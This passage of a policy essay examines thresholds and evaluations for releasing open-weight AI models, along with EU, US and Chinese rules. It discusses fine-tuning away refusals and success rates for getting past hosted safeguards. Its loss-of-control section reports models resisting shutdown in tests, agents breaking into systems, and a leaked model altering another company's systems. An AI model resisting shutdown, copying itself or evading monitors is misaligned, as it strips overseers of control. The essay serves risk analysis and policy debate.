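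Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of the model that Irregular hosted itself, which is closer to the position of an attacker who has downloaded the weights. The tests ranged from short technical tasks through multi-stage attacks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks, solving three that required several steps and a new approach when the first one failed.

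CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release. It judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2 also performed level with the best closed models of February on AISI's short hacking tasks. The two institutes reached similar conclusions about cyber ability with their own tests, so the finding depends less on either one's choice of tasks. CAISI also measured how well the model resisted prompts designed to defeat its refusals, which matters mainly for hosted copies.

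### Details too dangerous to publish

Readers can use a complete account of a fine-tuning attack to repeat it. This is a greater problem for open weights than for a closed model, because readers can download the same weights. The developer can put such material in a confidential annex, which might contain dangerous questions with their answers, fine-tuning data and settings, working software exploits, and the steps in making a weapon where the model helped most.

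The public part can still give the number and type of tasks, the scores, the margins of error and the approximate budget. A high score may attract attackers, but they can test the model themselves once the weights are public. A developer that withholds its sample size or margin of error on safety grounds should have to explain what harm publishing it would cause.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A large confidential annex reduces that benefit, so the public record should list each item withheld, the reason, and who has read it. It should also include the annex's hash, so that the developer can't rewrite the annex unnoticed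 after an incident. Some items can have a publication date. An attack on a software flaw becomes much less sensitive once most users have installed the fix, whereas a weapon-making procedure may have to stay secret indefinitely.

### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular file, release channel and set of tools. When one of these changes, the developer may need to repeat only some of the testing.

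| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including a minor update | The full tests, since the hash no longer matches |
| A smaller or compressed version | Tests of ability, and the estimate of how many attackers could run it |
| A wider release channel | The estimate of residual risk, counting only the safeguards that will still work |
| A better fine-tuning method or new tools | The tests after fine-tuning and with tools |
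| A stronger open-weight model from another developer | The comparison; the candidate's own score still stands |
| An outside result above the recorded estimate, or serious misuse | The tests that missed it, before any other release relies on them |

A developer that updates its model every few weeks will want a quicker check for minor updates. It could run a subset of the tasks and repeat the full test if the score moves. But with 50 tasks and a score near 61%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points in either direction, so the model could become considerably better at hacking without the check detecting it. Small checks are more useful for finding large, unexpected changes than for confirming that nothing has changed.

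A test run after the weights are published can still guide warnings and later releases, although the developer can't recall the weights. According to 程, DeepSeek says it will monitor public reports and research about its released models and accept reports of problems through a published contact. This gives it a way to learn that a test missed something. The test record should also state in advance which reports will lead to a new test. Otherwise, the developer can decide after each report that it wasn't serious enough to justify one.

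### How records go wrong

A developer can make almost any model pass by changing the threshold after seeing the score. If the hacking candidate's threshold moved from 70% to 73% a week after the test, the upper estimate of 72% would fall below it. There might be a good reason for the change, but readers can judge it only if the record keeps both versions, with their dates and an explanation. If the developer overwrites the old figure, the record won't show that the threshold changed.

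Leaving out runs can mislead readers just as badly. Suppose the candidate's true score is 61%. A set of 250 tasks has about a one-in-four chance of producing a score below 59%, which is low enough to pass after the 11 points of allowances. With four different sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. A record of only the passing set would look the same as one from an honest developer who had run a single test. Numbering the planned runs before testing makes a missing one easier to notice. The record should include runs that crashed and attacks that achieved nothing, because they show how hard the testers tried.

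A record can also mislead readers if it gives a conclusion without its uncertainty. A statement that the candidate scored 61%, below the red line of 70%, would be accurate, but most readers would take it as grounds for release. AISI is more careful with its simulated networks. It gives those results less weight and notes that they don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it couldn't plan and carry out a long operation. If planning was the obstacle, someone could overcome it after an open-weight release by building better software around the same weights, so the developer would need to leave a larger margin for what others might achieve later.

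## What laws and government programmes require

A government can require a developer to publish its risk threshold, to keep to the threshold it has published, or to meet a threshold set by the state. In the invented hacking example, the candidate's upper estimate of 72% was above its developer's threshold of 70%. A duty to publish would have shown outsiders the threshold, and a duty to keep to it would have stopped the release. Neither duty would have prevented the developer from setting its threshold at 80% instead. Only a threshold set by the state could do that, and none of the regimes in the table sets one for publishing weights.

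| Regime | Publish a threshold | Keep to it | Meet a threshold set by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report it to the regulator, with public summaries where necessary | Yes, for companies that sign the code | No, but the regulator can order a company to reduce a serious risk |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
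| US federal review | No | No | No |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty |

### When the EU's stricter rules apply

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads as one way of placing a model on the market, so a Chinese developer that offers weights to Europeans can fall under the Act.

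Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of most open models need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. A model whose licence excludes some users probably doesn't qualify, even if anyone can download it.

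The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses such risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers commonly estimate that figure by multiplying the number of weights used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. By this method, a model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, below the threshold, while one that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above it.

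A developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities don't present such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This power matters for open-weight models because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation.

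A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Act's preamble calls early notice especially valuable for planned open-source releases, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to carry out after release. That difficulty is also the best reason for ending the exemption. A permissive licence lets outsiders learn more about a model without reducing the danger of its abilities.

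People who modify the model usually take on no such duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone becomes the provider of a new model only if their modification used more than about a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer is normally the only company with a legal duty to assess what the altered versions could do.

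### What the Code of Practice asks

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns these duties into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

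A company that signs must sort each systemic risk into tiers before it decides whether to release a model. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must describe capabilities the model has not yet reached. The company may proceed only if every systemic risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but setting the criteria in advance keeps them from loosening their standards just before a release.

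The code also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimated its abilities, and safeguards that people evade or switch off. All three are larger problems for open weights, so a company that applied the code carefully would need a wider margin for a public download than for a hosted service, although the code doesn't specify how wide.

Companies must use testing methods at least as good as the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Testers must try to match the effort that realistic attackers would make to bring out the model's abilities, which for an open-weight model should include fine-tuning. Outside evaluators must normally take part. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data and widening access in stages among suitable safeguards, but of these two, only filtering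 still has an effect once the weights are public.

The code lets a company do less if its model is "similarly safe" to an existing one, and METR's (2025) template for company frameworks includes a section for this provision. The provision resembles the lowest tier of DeepSeek's rule, but the existing model can't serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its own risks are unacceptable, which should keep a recklessly published model from lowering the standard for the next one.

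The results go into a model report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and identify the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This covers much of what a good decision record contains, though most of the report stays confidential. It is due by the time the model reaches the market, but some companies can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could therefore receive the full report on an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

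### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a small open-weight developer could be fined a much larger share of its turnover than Google.

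A recall order can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine is more useful because it gives the developer a reason to test properly before release. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How much testing a regulator can demand

EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tests of AI models, drawing on workshops that the AI Office held. Several of its authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, and the proposal isn't official policy. Under the proposal, a required test would have to pass three checks.

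- **Suitable.** The test must reveal enough about the risk to be worth running. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to a particular route to harm, and follow sound measurement practice.
- **Necessary.** No other test that works at least as well may impose a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusion into the company's business.
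- **Balanced.** The burden must not clearly outweigh what the test reveals, given the model's risk and the company's size.

Three tests can help assess whether a model could help an attacker find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaw. BountyBench is more realistic and covers more of the attack, but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that neither of the others can provide at a lower cost. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and move to the others if the model did well or other evidence suggested a higher risk.

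Starting with a test that takes little effort to run makes sense because a model that fails when shown the flawed code is unlikely to find the flaw unaided. For open-weight models, this reasoning holds only if the testers have first removed the model's refusals. The most demanding test may also stop being informative. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, so a somewhat better model might come close to the maximum.

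In the balancing check, Mougan and colleagues treat open availability as an early sign of risk that could justify a heavier test. They would also weigh the test's burden against the company's release strategy and consider how far the company created its own constraints. A developer that announced a release date two weeks away would have a weak case for calling a three-week test disproportionate. A small laboratory with little money might have a better case, but releasing its model's weights would be just as irreversible as a large company's release. Mougan and colleagues want regulators to keep testing until they are adequately confident in the risk estimate, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a method for deciding when two tests are equally effective.

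### Two American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The larger model in the calculation above would count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside California's law. Many open-weight models probably fall outside California's law too.

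A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire any. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. If it changes its framework substantially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore raise its threshold, release the model and explain the change afterwards. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

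New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been the closest thing in American law to a threshold set by government, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The June version also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Amendments agreed at the signing brought the act close to California's law. One remaining difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

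Neither law exempts open weights. California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits a public download. The California law also has a marginal-risk rule, under which a model's output doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find similar information from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the existing source, but not a rival's open-weight model.

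### The federal review programme

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the order rules out any licensing or permit scheme. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, said the review was meant for models that mark a significant advance in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not for every new version.

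The National Security Agency will use a classified benchmark to set the threshold at which models qualify for review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Developers can still release models that exceed this threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary testing agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached such agreements more recently, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

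In August 2026, journalists reported that the detailed framework would leave out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for open models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described one specifically for models made by American companies. The administration completed the framework that month but had no plans to release it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, the public cannot confirm the exclusion or check whether it covers a model that a company first hosts and later publishes.

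Meta provides a real example of that last case. During a security test, a mistake by the outside testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it makes no sense for the new model to escape review just because Meta will give it away. He attributes the exclusion partly to an industry campaign, which he thinks was right to oppose a ban on open models but wrong to seek an exemption from safety rules.

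Critics of reviewing open models object that attackers will remove the safeguards anyway. Reviewers can meet this objection by testing the model with its safeguards removed. Such a review would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because it would be the last chance to prevent the release. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That is true, but it is a weaker reply because the developer of a closed model can still cut those people off.

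MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. He accepts that a ban would be hard to enforce abroad, but thinks it would keep most people away from these models because Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would have to comply. He is probably right about ordinary users and businesses. A ban would do less to stop a skilled group that already has a copy, and with biological weapons, one group may be enough to cause serious harm. He therefore wants cooperation with China, and suggests making access to the American market depend on passing the review.

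In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions then, but did not rule them out for later models. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and intervene when a threshold was crossed. It also recommended setting criteria for which models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights.

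NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". Epoch AI estimates that lag at about four months, which leaves little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect. NTIA also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). It is unrelated to the similarly named framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. The previous version was partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

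TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unreliable safeguards, in both open and closed models, among the risks that arise within models themselves. Users of open models can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. In closed models, one company designs the rules alone, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them. The passage doesn't specify a capability level at which a developer should withhold its weights. Elsewhere the framework grades risk by a system's use, capability and scale of deployment, but use and scale are hard for a developer to know before the public can download the model.

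Assessment under the framework combines a company's own tests, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, an official from one of the institutes that helped write it told 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The framework appears to be guidance rather than law. China's Foreign Ministry said it sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), and Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* called the first version non-binding. Companies may still take it seriously because the regulator that guided it also enforces binding rules.

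Those binding rules mostly cover activities other than releasing model weights. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover DeepSeek's chatbot but probably not the publication of its weights alone. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville also reports that Z.AI removed its public list of flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Outsiders will have to rely on what the state chooses to release to learn whether software makers fixed those flaws before attackers could download the model.

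## Whether open and closed developers can accept the same thresholds

None of these governments sets a threshold for publishing weights, so for now developers would have to agree on a common one themselves. They disagree about what it should measure as well as where to set it. Some would hold every release to the same limit on the harm that remains after safeguards. Some want a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones, and some count only the risk that a release adds to what is already public. Many companies oppose any special limit for open weights.

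The hypothetical hacking candidate shows how much the choice matters. Its developer would tolerate at most $50 million a year in added damage, which corresponded to a score of 70%. Allowing for error, the candidate's upper estimate was 72%, or about $54 million if the same trend continues. The strongest open-weight model already accounted for $20 million.

| Position | Would it allow a public download? |
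|---|---|
| One limit on residual risk for every release | No, because $54 million exceeds the limit; a hosted service could go ahead if its safeguards stopped enough attackers |
| A lower capability limit for open weights | No, because 72% exceeds the 70% limit for downloads; the limit for a hosted model would be higher |
| A limit on marginal risk only | Yes, if that limit is also $50 million, because the candidate adds at most about $34 million to what the open model already causes |
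| No special limits | Yes, unless somebody has firm evidence of unacceptable harm |

### One limit on harm, two on ability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to asking for the same limit for open and closed models. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He wants tests rather than assumptions to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He doesn't say what result should stop a release.

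The best argument for a single limit is that an attack harms its victims equally whether the attacker downloaded a model or bypassed a hosted model's safeguards. The open-weight publishers Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai also promised at Seoul to keep residual risk below a threshold, although each chose its own.

Open and closed developers could sign the same text if it set a common limit on harm and let their capability limits differ. Tse and colleagues propose a lower capability limit for open-weight models, which follows from the same limit on harm when a developer can't block misuse. Amodei also accepts that open weights may carry more risk.

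In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access, with a developer allowed to open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. Most models would remain public downloads. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a closed environment without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

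The proposal leaves the boundaries between tiers to future standards, so it wouldn't yet settle a disputed release. The comparison with medical data is also imperfect. Medical data and models can both leak, but a leaked model can help people far outside the research community cause harm.

### Counting only the added risk

Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling mainly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available. The best argument for this test is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one. The test also spares a small developer from having to estimate the total danger from AI, which the developer can't control.

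But even Thinking Machines says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier.

The comparison also changes whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this criticism of OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and describe the decision as tied to an internal framework and free of outside oversight. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by their capabilities, not only by how far they trail American ones. A developer can meet both criticisms by adding a fixed red line, but it would then be limiting more than marginal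 risk.

### The case against special limits

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. At the time, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's open letter as a response to Kimi K3's debut. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land. It had 235 by 2 August, when Willison described it in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

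Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that restrictions would make matters worse. If the world relied mostly on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure, and outsiders might not notice when one went wrong. Open models, it says, let many teams look for flaws and build defences, create competition, and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

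Signing the letter doesn't commit a company to publishing every model. OpenAI and Google, which offer mostly closed models, signed during the first weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. The letter opposes a ban and "premature restrictions", but a company could sign it and still hold back a model that failed a test.

Amodei also opposes a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

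He thinks rigorous testing before release should answer such questions, but it can answer only part of them. A test can show that a model helps design a pathogen or repair a program. The balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals will get a vaccine and how many companies will install the repair, which a test can't show.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the fullest case against precaution. The essay would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. Anyone proposing a restriction would need evidence that met a minimum level of confidence. Otherwise, it warns, companies would be pushed towards opening only models behind the frontier, and everyone else would have to rent the best AI from a few firms. DeepSeek's rule for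 its strictest tier has since moved in that direction.

The essay nevertheless accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document a considered release decision. That is more than most open-weight developers do now.

Its August 2025 claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages is now much harder to defend for cyberattacks, because Epoch AI's researchers have since built working Firefox attacks with a public model. The demand for confident evidence is also poorly suited to permanent decisions, because strong evidence that an open model is dangerous may come only after people have used it to do harm.

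### Whether common limits favour hosted models

AI Frontiers objects that closed developers' practices have shaped most existing standards. A company that controls access to its model can comply with licensing or liability rules far more easily than one that releases its model's weights. Laws that exempt cheap models don't solve this, because an open developer faces uncertain liability once its model exceeds the cost cut-off.

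The objection is valid for rules that prescribe particular precautions, such as a duty to check customers' identities, which makes no sense for a public download. A limit on harm is fairer because it lets each developer choose its precautions. An open developer could meet it by filtering training data or withholding a module, if those methods proved durable. The open developer would still face a lower capability limit, but that would reflect its weaker control over the model after release.

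AI Frontiers replies that risk management is a shared task, in which companies that repair software or sell synthetic DNA also reduce the danger. They do, but for hosted models as well as open ones. In the earlier example, an open model could add up to 0.00005 to an attacker's chance of success, and a hosted model up to 0.0005. If DNA suppliers stopped half of all attempts, both limits would double. The open developer could then publish a more capable model, but the hosted limit would still be ten times higher.

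Each side also has money at stake. The State of AI points out that closed developers would gain if Washington restricted their foreign open-weight competitors, while Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. These interests are a good reason to let someone else set the thresholds, but they don't show which thresholds are right.

### How much credit hosted safeguards deserve

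The tenfold difference assumes that a hosted service blocks 90% of attackers. The letter's signatories doubt such assumptions and note that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail". Anthropic found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which is evidence for both sides. The users made some progress before Anthropic stopped them, but no one could have cut off their access if they had been running downloaded weights.

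The answer depends on how many times one person can try. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, and the service bans a user after three attempts. That user has a 27% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). If the same person can open two more accounts, they get nine attempts and a 61% chance. The hosted model's limit should then be only 1.6 times the open model's (1 ÷ 0.61), not the ten times that a single attempt would imply (1 ÷ 0.1).

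A closed developer should therefore have to show that its safeguards justify its higher limit. Outside testers could try to misuse the live service with a stated budget and permission to open new accounts, and the developer would get credit only for the attackers it stopped. The developer should also account for theft, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the service's guardrails. This would address much of the complaint about bias, since open developers would know that their competitors' safeguards had faced a comparable test.

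### Restraint when a rival publishes

*Beyond the Binary* gives an example of one company showing restraint where another did not. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published its updated R1 the same month, and by July that model scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The example is imperfect because Anthropic did sell access to Opus 4 and, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks aren't equivalent to Anthropic's undisclosed tests for dangerous capabilities. But it shows how differently two companies could treat models of apparently similar general ability.

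A developer may see no point in withholding a dangerous model if rivals will release one anyway. Transformer described this temptation for American companies when DeepSeek released V3.2 without publishing any safety tests.

Holding back a release usually has some value even if a rival will soon publish an equal model, because it delays the harm. Suppose a release would add a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the rival will publish in four months. Holding back lowers the risk over the year by about 1 in 30,000. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the rival follows the example and waits out the year, the reduction grows by half, to 1 in 20,000 (0.75 × 0.000033 + 0.25 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00005). A rival is more likely to follow if the company publishes its tests and its reason for waiting.

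### What published frameworks commit companies to

Companies can't match each other's limits if they haven't stated them clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, scored the safety policies that twelve companies had published since the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

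Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best score on every criterion. If one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 60%, both average 30% but the ceiling is 60%. For the twelve companies the ceiling was 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying what others had already promised.

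| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies would gain least from copying one another in analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Common thresholds would therefore require most companies to write something new. Governance would be easier to improve by copying, since Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median score was zero.

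The scores measure companies' written policies. A company might test more carefully than its policy requires, or ignore the policy. The scores also involve judgement, and they reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The ranking is out of date because Anthropic and Meta have since revised their frameworks, and DeepSeek had no framework to assess. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies weakened their commitments in revisions without explaining why.

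### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI says it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

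Such a clause has a sensible rationale. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard may burden honest users without stopping any attackers. But if one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival did, a third can cite both as grounds for doing the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. At most one developer can have such a lead at any time, so if every developer adopted this condition, only the leader would ever have to pause, and no developer would have to in a close race.

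Anthropic can still choose to delay a model, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so. 刘 reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival are more dangerous for open weights, because an open developer can't retrieve a model after releasing it. A hosted developer can restore its safeguards when the rival does. A rival's release may change an open developer's estimate of marginal risk, but it should not change the developer's red line.

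### Loss of control as a reason to withhold weights

Developers with the same red lines can still disagree about how open release affects risk. DeepSeek and a team from Concordia AI and Z.AI (Tse and colleagues) both use the red lines in Framework 2.0, which include loss of control. DeepSeek makes loss of control one of four areas in which a model can fail to qualify for public download. According to 刘, DeepSeek describes the danger as people losing the ability to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down. Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control among the risks that open release aggravates, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

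Tse and colleagues would also suspend the release of a model that crossed the loss-of-control red line, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. But DeepSeek applies its extra conditions for public download to loss of control as well as to cyberattack.

Events so far support Tse and colleagues. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model when it altered another company's systems. A developer can lose control of a model during training or testing, before deciding whether to publish it. Open weights also let outside researchers study why a model resists shutdown.

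Openness could still plausibly make things worse. A closed model that tried to run outside its developer's control would first have to steal its own weights, while an open one could download them from a public site. A developer can shut down a hosted model everywhere at once, but not thousands of private copies. Users can also train away a model's willingness to be shut down, deliberately or by accident. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that community fine-tuning introduces unpredictable behaviour. They also list as an accident risk that a flaw in an open model, such as the ability to game monitoring, could spread to many products built on it.

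None of these arguments is direct evidence. The tests in which DeepSeek's models resisted shutdown measured how particular models behaved, not whether publishing them increased the danger. A better experiment would take one open model and several popular altered versions, give them all the same tools, and measure how often each resists shutdown or copies itself to another machine. If the altered versions did either far more often than the original, DeepSeek's position would be stronger. The experiment would not measure how hard it is to shut down scattered copies. Researchers could study that separately by trying to trace and stop harmless copies.

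According to 凤凰网科技, DeepSeek also tests a model's tendencies, but the results apply only to the version tested because fine-tuning may change those tendencies. Thinking Machines also treated loss of control as relevant to release when it had Apollo Research test Inkling. It reports that its outside testers found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models.

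Until somebody runs the comparison, developers would do better to keep loss of control as a ground for withholding weights, as DeepSeek does, without claiming that openness is known to increase it. There is little evidence either way, and a mistaken decision to withhold weights can be reversed later, unlike a mistaken release. Even if developers agreed on this, reviewers would have few safeguards to credit. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research.

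### Routes to agreement

Developers and governments could seek agreement in several ways, each of which asks something different of the two sides.

| Route | What open developers would accept | What closed developers would accept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common red lines, separate capability limits | A lower capability limit for downloads | Outside tests of the safeguards that justify their higher limit | Converting harm into test scores |
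| Shared test suites | Tests after adversarial fine-tuning, with published results | The same tests, on versions that don't refuse | Keeping the questions secret and up to date |
| A neutral body that maintains the reference set | A baseline they can't choose | Access to their models for comparison | Finding a body that Americans and Chinese both trust |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | Delay while an approved tester works | Results from foreign testers | Governments' willingness to rely on each other |

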